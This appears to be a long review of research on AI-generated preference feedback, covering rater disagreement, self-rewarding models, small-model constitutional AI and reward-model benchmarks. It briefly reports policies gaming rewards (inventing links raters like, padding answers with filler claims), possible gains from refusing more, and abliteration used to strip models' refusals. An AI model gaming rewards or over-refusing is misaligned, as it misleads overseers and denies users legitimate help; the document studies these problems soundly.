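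The effect also appears in simulations of the small panels used in practice. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) repeatedly drew five ratings of AI-generated images from a particular group and compared them with five from everyone else. When rating for bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 images that the other panels had passed. Panels of White raters passed 17 images that the other panels had flagged.

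A rater's background is a weak guide to individual judgments. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Raters' traits can't explain why one prompt is rated more harmful than another, so they account for more than 2.3% of the disagreement between people. But much of that disagreement must come from individual opinions, different uses of the scale, or carelessness.

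People disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm, such as one asking which objects used in self-harm appear most often in the academic literature. They would disagree less on an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

These studies asked people to rate single items, whereas a preference label compares two responses. If one group rates everything ten points more harmful than another, both groups can still choose the same response in every pair. Their choices would differ only if they ranked the responses differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) comes closer to measuring differences in ranking, by comparing how strongly different groups' scores respond to the severity of the harm. The evidence on single ratings probably overstates how much preference labels would change with a different group of workers.

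When groups rank responses differently, a majority vote removes the minority's view along with random errors. An AI labeller that predicts the majority will then look accurate even if some groups would reject many of its choices. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds in a statistical model designed to discard noisy labels but keep consistent differences between groups. Models trained on the resulting labels did significantly better than models trained on labels combined by traditional methods, which suggests that some of what those methods discard is useful.

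### Telling AI errors from human errors

A low agreement score could mean that the AI labeller is inaccurate or that the human labels are unreliable. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that AI judges of safety agreed with people on only 62% to 71% of comparisons. Every judge scored below 60% on self-harm, while the best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. The models may be poor at judging self-harm, but people also disagree about some self-harm questions, as the prompt in *PluriHarms* shows, and no labeller could score well on those. We would need to know how often people agree with each other in each category to separate these explanations.

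*IndicSafe* (2026) favours the second explanation for its own results. GPT-4o's safety labels for text in South Asian languages agreed with those of bilingual annotators at a kappa of 0.64, or 0.67 with partial credit for near misses such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe". The paper concludes that many of the differences were borderline cases, but an increase of 0.03 is weak support for that.

Some of the gap must be AI error. When Oesterling and colleagues had five OpenAI and Alibaba models label responses about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. If each response has a correct label, one model is wrong in every disagreement, so the pair's average error rate is at least 5% to 10%. A reward model trained on human labels also predicted workers' helpfulness choices better than PaLM 2 Large did. Random human error can't explain that difference, because noise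 in the test labels lowers both models' accuracy. The reward model had learned either to judge helpfulness better than PaLM 2 Large or to reproduce a habit of the workers.

Having several people label each pair helps because it allows researchers to estimate everyone's accuracy without knowing the right answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces this idea to a method from 1979, which estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. With independent errors, the agreement formula can be rewritten as

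$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a-1)(2h-1)$$

Suppose an AI labeller agrees with one person on 74% of pairs and with another on 66%, while the two people agree with each other on 62%. These rates give three equations for the three labellers' accuracies, and the solution is that the AI is right 90% of the time and the people 80% and 70%. Someone who saw only the AI's agreement with the second person might have blamed the AI for most of the disagreement. The method fails if the two people share a habit that the AI lacks, because their shared mistakes will count as evidence that they are right.

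*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) applied a simpler version of this test to ratings of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions. An average of five crowdworkers rated each of 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 agreed with their average score at 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. o3 therefore predicted the group's opinion better than a typical member did. When the researchers read the cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, they usually sided with o3. The crowdworkers may have known little about the subject or spent too little time on it.

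Experts who relabel the data can find mistakes that a whole group of crowdworkers shares, but only if they work without seeing the models' answers. The annotator in Ren and colleagues' companion-chatbot benchmark did see them. Experts also have their own opinions, and on questions of value their judgment is only one more view.

Kundu and colleagues' AI-trained reward model won on 500 unanimously labelled pairs. Unanimous labels contain little random error, so this is good evidence that many apparent errors in AI harmlessness labels are human errors. But unanimous pairs tend to be easy, so the result is weaker evidence about close calls.

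Lee and colleagues' AI labels disagreed with human labels on 28% of harmlessness pairs, yet training on the AI labels produced a more harmless policy than training on the human labels did. This would be surprising if most of the disagreements were serious AI errors, although the policy may have been more harmless partly because it refused more. For general instructions, *AlpacaFarm* found that human labels led to better models than GPT-4's labels did, which suggests that the AI labels missed something that people value.

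However, the people who rate a trained policy can have the same habits as the people who labelled its training data. If both groups like responses with links but don't click on them, a policy that invents links will win the final comparison too. Checking the links would reveal the problem, but asking more people which response they prefer might not.

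## Does AI feedback still help when the labeller is no stronger than the model it trains?

AI feedback can still help when the labeller is no stronger than the policy, but some of its best-known successes probably depended heavily on a strong model labelling for a weaker one. In Google's main experiments, for example, PaLM 2 Large labelled responses for a policy built on PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Each label passes on a little of the larger model's judgment, so the policy should improve somewhat. If this were the whole benefit, a developer could get it more simply by training the policy to imitate the larger model's answers, and a company whose own model is already the strongest available would gain nothing.

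### Imitating the labeller instead

Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this objection in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models at the time were trained by SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then on the stronger GPT-4's labels for pairs of responses. The labels brought large improvements, but they were also the first training signal the policy received from GPT-4. The researchers therefore compared this recipe with SFT on answers that GPT-4 had written.

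The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The runs with feedback used 10% of the prompts for SFT and 90% for preference labels, because a test on Llama 7B had shown that SFT on more prompts added little. Each labelled pair contained one response from the model that wrote the SFT answers and one from the policy. DPO then trained the policy on the labels. The runs without feedback used all the prompts for SFT.

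The results come from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model compares the policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The policy's score is its win rate. The language model that judged the test also labelled the training pairs, using the same prompt.

After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, labels from GPT-4 or Claude usually raised the win rate by more than ten points. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But SFT on the labeller's own answers, without preference labels, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and gave the labels, the labels added little or nothing.

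For Mistral 7B, GPT-4's labels raised the win rate by 14.4 points with DPO but by at most 3.4 points with PPO. The researchers think their limited computing budget may explain the smaller gain with PPO. They put the advantage of SFT on GPT-4's answers at about 20 points. It isn't clear whether they measured this from the GPT-3.5 SFT model or from the PPO model, but either way SFT on GPT-4's answers beat DPO by roughly six to nine points.

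Sharma and colleagues illustrate one explanation with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. A weak student mostly writes responses around the 40th percentile of quality, while a strong teacher's are around the 80th. The researchers simulated a perfect labeller by labelling 500,000 pairs of the student's responses according to their true quality. Training on these labels improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more. As with Google's training objective, a higher reward multiplies the student's existing odds of giving a response, so it does little for responses that the student almost never writes. A response that the student writes once in ten million tries will probably not appear in any of the pairs, so the labeller cannot prefer it.

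This explanation doesn't quite fit the main experiments, because every training pair included a response from the SFT teacher, so the data contained excellent responses when GPT-4 was the teacher. GPT-4 may have preferred its own response to the weaker model's almost every time. The policy would then have learned little from the labels beyond how to write like GPT-4, which it had already learned from SFT.

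The base model also limited the gains. When the researchers swapped preference data between two policies, Mistral 7B scored 71% with pairs made from its own responses and 69% with pairs made from Llama 7B's. Llama 7B scored 45% with its own pairs and 48% with Mistral's. Mistral led by 23 to 24 points with either dataset, so the labels probably didn't cause Llama's small gain.

Using a model as the evaluator makes these results harder to interpret. GPT-4's judgments should favour a policy trained on GPT-4's labels, which, as the researchers point out, makes the success of plain SFT more surprising. But GPT-4 may also favour text that resembles its own, and SFT on its answers produces such text. The same problem affects the runs where Claude was used for every role. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of SFT's advantage people would notice.

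In the abstract, the researchers attribute the gains from AI feedback "virtually entirely" to weak SFT teachers, but in the conclusion they say only that the gains might be an artifact of the mismatch. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments covered only general instructions. The researchers suggest that AI feedback could still be a cheap way to train for safety. They caution against applying the result to human feedback, because comparing answers takes people less effort than writing them, while a language model may need more computation to read two long responses than to write one.

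### Preference labels from weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used no strong labeller. They argue that preference training needs one response to be better than the other, but neither has to be as good as what the model being trained already writes. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which was normally about six for Llama 3.2 3B.

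| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings, but training it to prefer three headings to two made it write far more than three. The preference labels favoured more headings without setting a limit, and by the end the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. Preference training can therefore take a policy beyond the level of a weak labeller, but it can also exaggerate a harmless preference until the output is useless.

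The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it came from data with no responses better than the 8B model could already write.

In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues modified the recipe for Tülu 3, a leading open model. The original recipe collects responses to 271,000 prompts from models with up to 72B parameters. GPT-4o scores the responses at a cost of about $10,000, and the scores provide preference labels for training an 8B model. Geng and colleagues instead had a 3B model and a 1.5B model answer the same prompts, and always labelled the 3B model's response as better. The resulting 8B model matched Tülu 3 on a set of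 11 benchmarks.

They also proved for logistic regression, a much simpler type of model, that the difference between two teachers can point a student in the right direction even when each teacher is misleading. Roughly, a mistake that both responses share doesn't push the policy either way.

This is strong evidence that preference training can work without passing on a superior model's judgment. But no model judged anything in the large experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that weak models are good labellers. The 8B model had also already been through SFT, so the strong models were missing only from the preference stage. The benchmarks mostly test abilities like maths and factual knowledge, so the result may not apply to harmlessness or to what users like.

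### Models that judge their own responses

Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF used a labeller and policy of the same size, which makes it closer to a real test of weak judges. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) went further and used a single model as both policy and labeller, so that any improvement in its judgment could feed into later training.

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model trained only on the answers wrote the reasoning and scores for the judging examples, and the researchers kept the examples whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for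 DPO, and the updated model labelled the responses in the next round.

| Stage | New training data | Label agreement | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | Human-written answers | 65.1% | – |
| Iteration 1 | Judging examples | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| Iteration 2 | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| Iteration 3 | 6,942 self-labelled pairs | 81.7% | 20.4% |

The policy's win rate doubled between the first and third iterations, but the judge's agreement with humans rose by only three points. Examples filtered by human rankings had already raised it by almost 14 points. Some of the later gain could be luck, since there were only 541 test examples, and two of the other four measures of judging didn't improve between the second and third iterations. Most of the policy's improvement therefore seems to have come from a nearly constant judge labelling new responses.

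Some of the improvement may also reflect a preference for length, because the average response became more than twice as long. GPT-4 judged the win rates, and the researchers' own blind ratings on 50 instructions showed the same trend, but longer responses could have swayed both GPT-4 and the researchers. The training also relied on two other models, Llama 2-Chat 70B to write the new prompts and Claude 2 to help decide when to stop each run.

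Between the first and third iterations, the average score for writing, humanities and similar tasks rose from 8.55 to 9.10 out of 10, but the score for maths, code and reasoning rose less, from 3.83 to 4.17. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They also found that training on preference pairs helped but adding only the best responses as new SFT examples didn't, which agrees with Geng and colleagues' results.

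Later work has tried to keep the judge improving. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the rapid saturation of earlier methods to training that improved the model's responses but neglected its judging. In its method, the model also judges its own judgments and is trained on the results. Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, and its judging improved too.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a judge of text about images. An 11B model trained itself for four rounds without a stronger teacher and became comparable to Claude 3.5 on one of two benchmarks. It improved by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one. Judges can evidently improve without a stronger model, at least for a few rounds.

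An improving judge can also make training less stable. If the policy starts to favour a bad habit and also labels the next round, it may reward that habit more strongly. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a judge that changes with the policy to a frozen copy, and hypothesises that the frozen one may be better for training even if it is weaker, because its standards stay the same. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) says purely self-generated feedback is often unstable, and gives the self-judging model one answer from a stronger teacher as a reference. This brings back some of the outside help that self-rewarding training was meant to avoid.

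Theoretical support for self-rewarding training is limited. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) provides mathematical guarantees for a version in which the reward is the log-probability the model already assigns to a response. If a model writes one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, this reward favours the first. That helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but it also strengthens common misconceptions. The guarantees don't cover a model that writes out its judgments, as Yuan and colleagues' model did.

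### When is judging easier than writing?

A model can learn from its own judgments without being a better judge than writer. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability p and, when shown one right and one wrong answer, picks the right one with probability q. If it writes two answers independently and keeps the one it prefers, its accuracy rises by

$$\text{gain} = 2p(1-p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

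Suppose a model answers correctly half the time and then chooses between two of its own answers. If it picks the right one 60% of the time when exactly one is right, its accuracy rises by five percentage points. Any rate above 50% on those pairs gives some gain. But if the model answers correctly only 1% of the time, even perfect judgment adds only about one point, because nearly all pairs contain two wrong answers.

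Judging an answer tends to be easier than writing it when the finished answer reveals an error that was hard to see during writing, such as a total that doesn't add up. Harmlessness is probably a favourable case for another reason. A model trained only to be helpful may explain how to rob a bank because its training didn't reward refusal, even though it can identify robbery as harmful. A labelling prompt makes harm the explicit question. This may help explain why Anthropic's original 52B experiments worked without a stronger labeller.

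Judging an answer is no easier than writing one when the same gap in knowledge affects both. A model that wrongly believes a treaty was signed in 1815 will tend to write 1815 and to prefer answers that give that date. Then q is below one half, and training on the model's choices makes the model worse. In maths, checking an answer can take as much work as solving the problem. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on maths, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

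*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain from filtering their own answers to school maths problems. The table shows the change in percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models under three ways of judging the answers.

| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Multiple choice | Score after chain of thought | Tournament between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
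| 1.8B | 32.8% | +2.7 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 4B | 50.2% | +4.6 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| 32B | 70.3% | −2.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +2.5 | +6.4 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, which suggests a minimum size for useful self-judgment on this task. Above that size, larger models didn't reliably gain more. The judging method often mattered more than size. For example, the 14B model lost almost six points with multiple choice but gained three with a tournament.

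### Can small models use constitutional AI?

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, proposes a much higher minimum model size. She repeated Anthropic's constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3 8B, using DPO for the final stage, and concluded that self-improvement may only emerge in larger models. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Some responses ended by repeating pleasantries such as "Have a great day! :)", which Zhang describes as model collapse.

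Zhang traced the repetition to the 8B model's revised answers, many of which contained repeated emojis. SFT then taught the model to repeat itself. Because the preference labels came from GPT-4o, neither the collapse nor the safety gain is good evidence about the quality of an 8B labeller's feedback. There are also no results for the model between the SFT and DPO stages, so their effects can't be separated.

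The loss of helpfulness may have a similar cause. Zhang attributes it to the model refusing some toxic questions, but MT-Bench mostly contains ordinary tasks. The score for the first turn of each conversation fell by only 0.2 points, while the score for the second fell by 1.0. A repetitive first answer may have disrupted the second.

Zhang argues that Anthropic's 52B model avoided the problem because of its size. She didn't test a larger model, and the two experiments also differed in their starting models, data and training algorithms. Removing the repeated emojis before SFT, as she recommends, might have been enough to prevent the collapse at 8B.

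Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, compared how well four models with 7B to 9B parameters could correct their own answers. They first used abliteration to suppress each model's tendency to refuse, then had it answer 90 harmful prompts, critique its answers and rewrite them. They did no further training, so the experiment tests only the critique-and-revision step.

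The two models based on Llama 3.1 8B reduced harm the most. The better one, a version trained to reason on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, removed all harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B improved little because they often failed to detect the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Ordinary Llama 3.1 often detected the problem but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content.

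General ability doesn't explain this ranking. After abliteration, the DeepSeek distillation scored 56% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the other three scored between 68% and 71%. Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that its reasoning helped. If so, that would favour training a model to reason over making it larger, although this one learned to reason from a stronger teacher model.

Abliteration may have caused some of the failures. It lowered Qwen's score on a test of everyday morality from 74% to 54%, close to chance, because the model began answering "no" almost every time it was asked whether something was wrong. Qwen still scored between 68% and 88% on multiple-choice questions about safety. A preference label is also a multiple-choice answer, so a model that writes poor critiques could still be a usable labeller.

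Kyrychenko and colleagues' experiment is a better test of small labellers, because Llama-3-8B supplied the preference labels for an 8B policy. The policy still became safer on standard benchmarks, so basic safety training is unlikely to need a labeller anywhere near 52B parameters.

A poor prompt can also make a labeller look less capable than it is. Yuan and colleagues' 70B SFT baseline agreed with human rankings on 65% of pairs with one five-point scoring prompt and on only 27% with another.

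## On which kinds of helpfulness does AI feedback fall short of human feedback?

AI judges do worst at checking whether a response follows exact instructions and at predicting what a particular person will like. They do better on factual accuracy, maths and code, where more capable models also make fewer mistakes. Open-ended writing is harder to assess because people disagree about it and the tests partly measure people's taste in length and formatting.

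Most of this evidence compares AI judges with an answer key or with votes, not with paid human labellers, so it shows where AI feedback goes wrong but not whether human labels would be better. Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels on helpful dialogue, and the policies trained on them tied. But their data mixed all of these kinds of request, so a weakness in one could go unnoticed.

### A common measure

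*RewardBench 2* gives separate scores for several kinds of helpfulness. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users. For each prompt in the first five categories below, the judge has to find the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere built each category differently:

- **Factuality (475 prompts).** Some of the wrong responses contain natural mistakes, while others come from models told to make subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed.
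- **Exact instructions (160).** The researchers added a constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checked which responses obeyed it. All four responses come from the same model, so they should be about equally good otherwise.
- **Maths (183).** The most common answer among several models' attempts served as a provisional key, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.
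- **Safety (450).** The right response handles a harmful request properly, usually by refusing at least part of it. GPT-4o graded the responses against written rules, and the researchers checked every item.
- **Focus (495).** A language model slightly rewrote the user's prompt, and the three wrong responses answer the rewritten version. The researchers checked that this method worked, but not each item.
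- **Ties (102).** These questions have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

In the ties category, a judge has to score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Suppose it scores red 2.0, green 1.7 and brown 0.5. The judge does well because the gap between the worst right answer and the best wrong one is 1.2, much larger than the 0.3 between red and green. If it scored green 1.0, the order would still be right, but a policy trained on its scores would learn to say "red" almost as strongly as it learned to avoid "brown".

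None of the categories tests whether a judge can pick the response people like best. The researchers chose questions with checkable answers because preferences are subjective. A judge could therefore get every item right and still assess subjective quality poorly. A judge that predicts users' choices well could also score badly if those users tend to miss errors.

The table gives percentage scores for three general-purpose models prompted to act as judges and three trained reward models. The researchers tried two prompts with each general-purpose model and reported the better result.

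| Judge | Factuality | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, trained | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Allen Institute 8B, trained | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |
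| Allen Institute 70B, trained | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

Every judge in the table scored lowest on exact instructions. That category has only 160 items, so a five-point lead in it is weak evidence that one judge is better than another. The Gemini models were clearly better than the trained reward models at maths, but mostly worse at noticing when a response answered a different question.

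The researchers also trained 8B and 70B reward models on the same data, which shows how size affects results in each category. The table gives the change in percentage points from 8B to 70B for three combinations of starting model and data. Tulu 3 is the Allen Institute's own model family.

| Starting model and training data | Factuality | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
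| Tulu 3, one dataset | +5.3 | −3.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | −8.1 | +17.0 |
| Tulu 3, two datasets | +7.5 | −1.9 | +9.9 | −2.9 | −11.1 | +22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, two datasets | +7.0 | −2.5 | +8.2 | −1.2 | −4.2 | +11.9 |

Larger reward models were better at facts, maths and ties, but no better at exact instructions or safety, and worse at focus. The researchers tried many training settings at 8B and only the most promising ones at 70B, then reported the best run at each size. This favours the smaller models and may explain some of the larger models' apparent shortfalls.

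Small differences in these scores also seem to matter little for training. Nine reward models from the same family as the policy scored between 50% and 69% on the benchmark, and the policies trained with them all averaged about 60% on a set of ordinary tests, up from 54% before training. Three reward models built on a different family scored higher, between 69% and 73%, but the policies trained with them averaged only 55% to 56%.

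### Scores for newer models

Lail and Markham (2026), who work at the company Composo AI, report more recent scores in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They tested GPT-5.4 and four other models on every category except ties, with reasoning switched off. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10, either once or eight times with the scores averaged.

| Judge | One score | Average of eight |
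|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GPT-5.4's 71.7% is not directly comparable with the older Gemini models' higher scores, because Lail and Markham marked every tie for first place as wrong, while the original scoring gives partial credit. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of items when each response was scored once, and on 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. If about 60% of the broken ties went to the right response, that alone would explain the gain of ten percentage points from averaging. Averaging may therefore help mostly because a ten-point scale is too coarse to separate good responses.

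The best result, 85.8%, came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than some others in the test. It used eight scores and an extra sentence in the prompt saying what to look for in that category. For GPT-5.4 with a single score, the extra sentence added 12 points in maths and about three in safety, but made no clear difference in factuality or focus. To use this method, a developer with a mixed set of prompts would first have to sort them by category.

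### Errors in the answer key

Some of the "right" answers in these benchmarks are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them in seven benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2*, which Land had helped to write. They used a statistical model from educational testing, in which the probability that a judge agrees with the answer key is

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

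Here θ is the judge's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak judges from strong ones. The floor c is the chance that a very weak judge agrees with the key, and the ceiling d is the same chance for an extremely strong judge. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the best judges consistently choose another answer, d will be close to 0, and the key is probably wrong.

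Land and Bikel used results from 114 models to fit each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. Setting d to 0 gave a better fit for 874 of about 19,000 items. Of these, 81% were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. In an older benchmark, one answer labelled as better is that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

The check on the flagged items was also done by AI. GPT-5.4 made the final decision by combining the opinions of several strong models. If all strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct answer, and GPT-5.4 may well agree with them.

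The leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, agreed with 78% of the errors the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on about 40 million pairs from public datasets. Those pairs may have included some of the test items, or the developers may have tuned the model too closely to this type of benchmark. Its scores of 66.3% on exact instructions and 84.6% on factuality are therefore weak evidence that a small reward model can outdo the best prompted judges.

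### Factual accuracy

To judge accuracy, a labeller has to know the relevant facts or look them up. One wrong response about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six, which may sound plausible to someone who doesn't know the game. Larger models store more facts, which probably explains why 70B reward models did better here. But size doesn't help with recent events or private information, so even a very capable labeller sometimes needs a search tool.

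Reward models seem to learn to judge accuracy quite well from GPT-4o's labels. Small reward models trained on the Allen Institute's own dataset of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o scored 69% to 75% on factuality. The same models scored 60% to 63% when trained on 80,000 pairs selected from existing public datasets. Some of this difference may come from the larger dataset. GPT-4o also helped decide which answers the test counts as correct, so a reward model that learned GPT-4o's mistakes could score higher for repeating them.

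Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73% on factuality, even though the researchers kept only items where it had picked the right response when asked which was most accurate. In the benchmark, it had to pick the best response overall, so it may have given too much weight to other qualities. But telling GPT-5.4 to focus on facts made little difference, which makes this explanation less convincing. Claude may also have got some items right by luck the first time.

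Human labellers also miss factual errors. Land and Bikel cite earlier work showing that both human and AI preference labels give too little weight to accuracy and too much to surface features. Human feedback therefore isn't necessarily better on accuracy, but none of these studies tests whether it is.

Checking claims automatically against a source doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several rewards designed to improve accuracy and finds that they mostly reward length, format or brevity. One increases with the number of filler claims, so it can teach a policy to pad its answers even if it counts true statements correctly. Filler claims appear in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that answers at length. Another reward looks up Wikipedia pages by title, so its accuracy check doesn't work for ordinary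 questions, which have no title.

### Exact instructions

Checking whether an answer follows an exact instruction requires almost no knowledge. A labeller only has to read carefully enough to notice one "u" in a long answer, or one sentence without an emoji. People can do this, but find it tedious. Language models are probably bad at it partly because they process text as tokens, not letters.

GPT-5.4 scored 34% when it gave each response a single score and 49% when it gave eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62%, which suggests that reasoning before answering helps, since the model can work through the response line by line. However, the two studies treated ties differently. Using a larger model may not help, since the 70B reward models did no better than the 8B ones.

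A short program can check many of these instructions perfectly, as the benchmark's answer key shows, so developers need neither human nor AI feedback for them. Instructions like "keep it short but don't leave out anything important" are harder because no simple program can check them. The researchers removed some strict constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them made the responses much worse. *RewardBench 2* therefore doesn't show how a judge would weigh obedience against quality, which is a matter of preference.

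### Maths and code

To judge an answer to a maths problem, a labeller has to be able to solve the problem, or at least follow the solution well enough to find a mistake. The underlying model's skill at maths matters more than its size. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at maths, scored up to 71.6%, slightly more than the 69.9% scored by the one built on Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 89.8% also fits this explanation, as does GPT-5.4's gain of 12 points when its prompt told it to check the reasoning.

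Most crowdworkers can't reliably check college-level calculus, so ordinary human feedback is also poor there. When a problem has a known answer, developers can compare the policy's answer with it, and they can run tests on code. Labellers are mostly useful for judging what these checks leave out, such as whether an explanation is clear or whether another programmer could maintain the code.

### Open-ended writing

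There may be no answer key for an essay, a piece of advice or a story. A labeller has to know what readers value, and it isn't obvious that larger models are better at judging this. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested in *WorldPM* whether reward models get better at it with more parameters and training data. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on these pairs.

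All three model sizes (1.5B, 7B and 72B) improved steadily with more data on tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as answers with inserted factual errors. The 72B model also improved on all six tests with checkable answers in maths, code, knowledge and instruction following, but the 7B model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model didn't improve on any.

On subjective tests, none of the models kept improving with more data, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots), choices by trained annotators, and labels from GPT-4.

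Wang and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the 72B model relied heavily on length. It picked the more popular answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more data, the model became less dependent on length and formatting, so it agreed less with voters who like long, heavily formatted responses. When the researchers corrected for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on two of the three subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help.

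They also fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on ordinary preference data. The largest set had about 800,000 pairs, and the table gives the resulting accuracy on that set, corrected for style. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Source of the right answer | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Individual users | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| General helpfulness | GPT-4, with human checks | 79.3% | 80.9% |
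| Exact instructions (IFEval) | Programs | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | Known answers | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Known answers | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | Known answers | 76.8% | 82.4% |

Size helped most with knowledge and code, and least with Arena votes and general helpfulness. The gain on Arena votes was only about two to three points with any of the fine-tuning sets. The evidence that size doesn't help with exact instructions is mixed, because the gain was six to seven points with the two smaller sets.

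These experiments scaled up a model trained on human votes, so they don't directly show how well an AI labeller would do. But they suggest that the difficulty with taste isn't just due to a shortage of human data. In a smaller test, a 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs predicted 62.8% of Arena votes, and one trained only on the site's maths section predicted 62.9%. The models apparently learned a general idea of a good answer that carries over between subjects, but little about what Arena users like.

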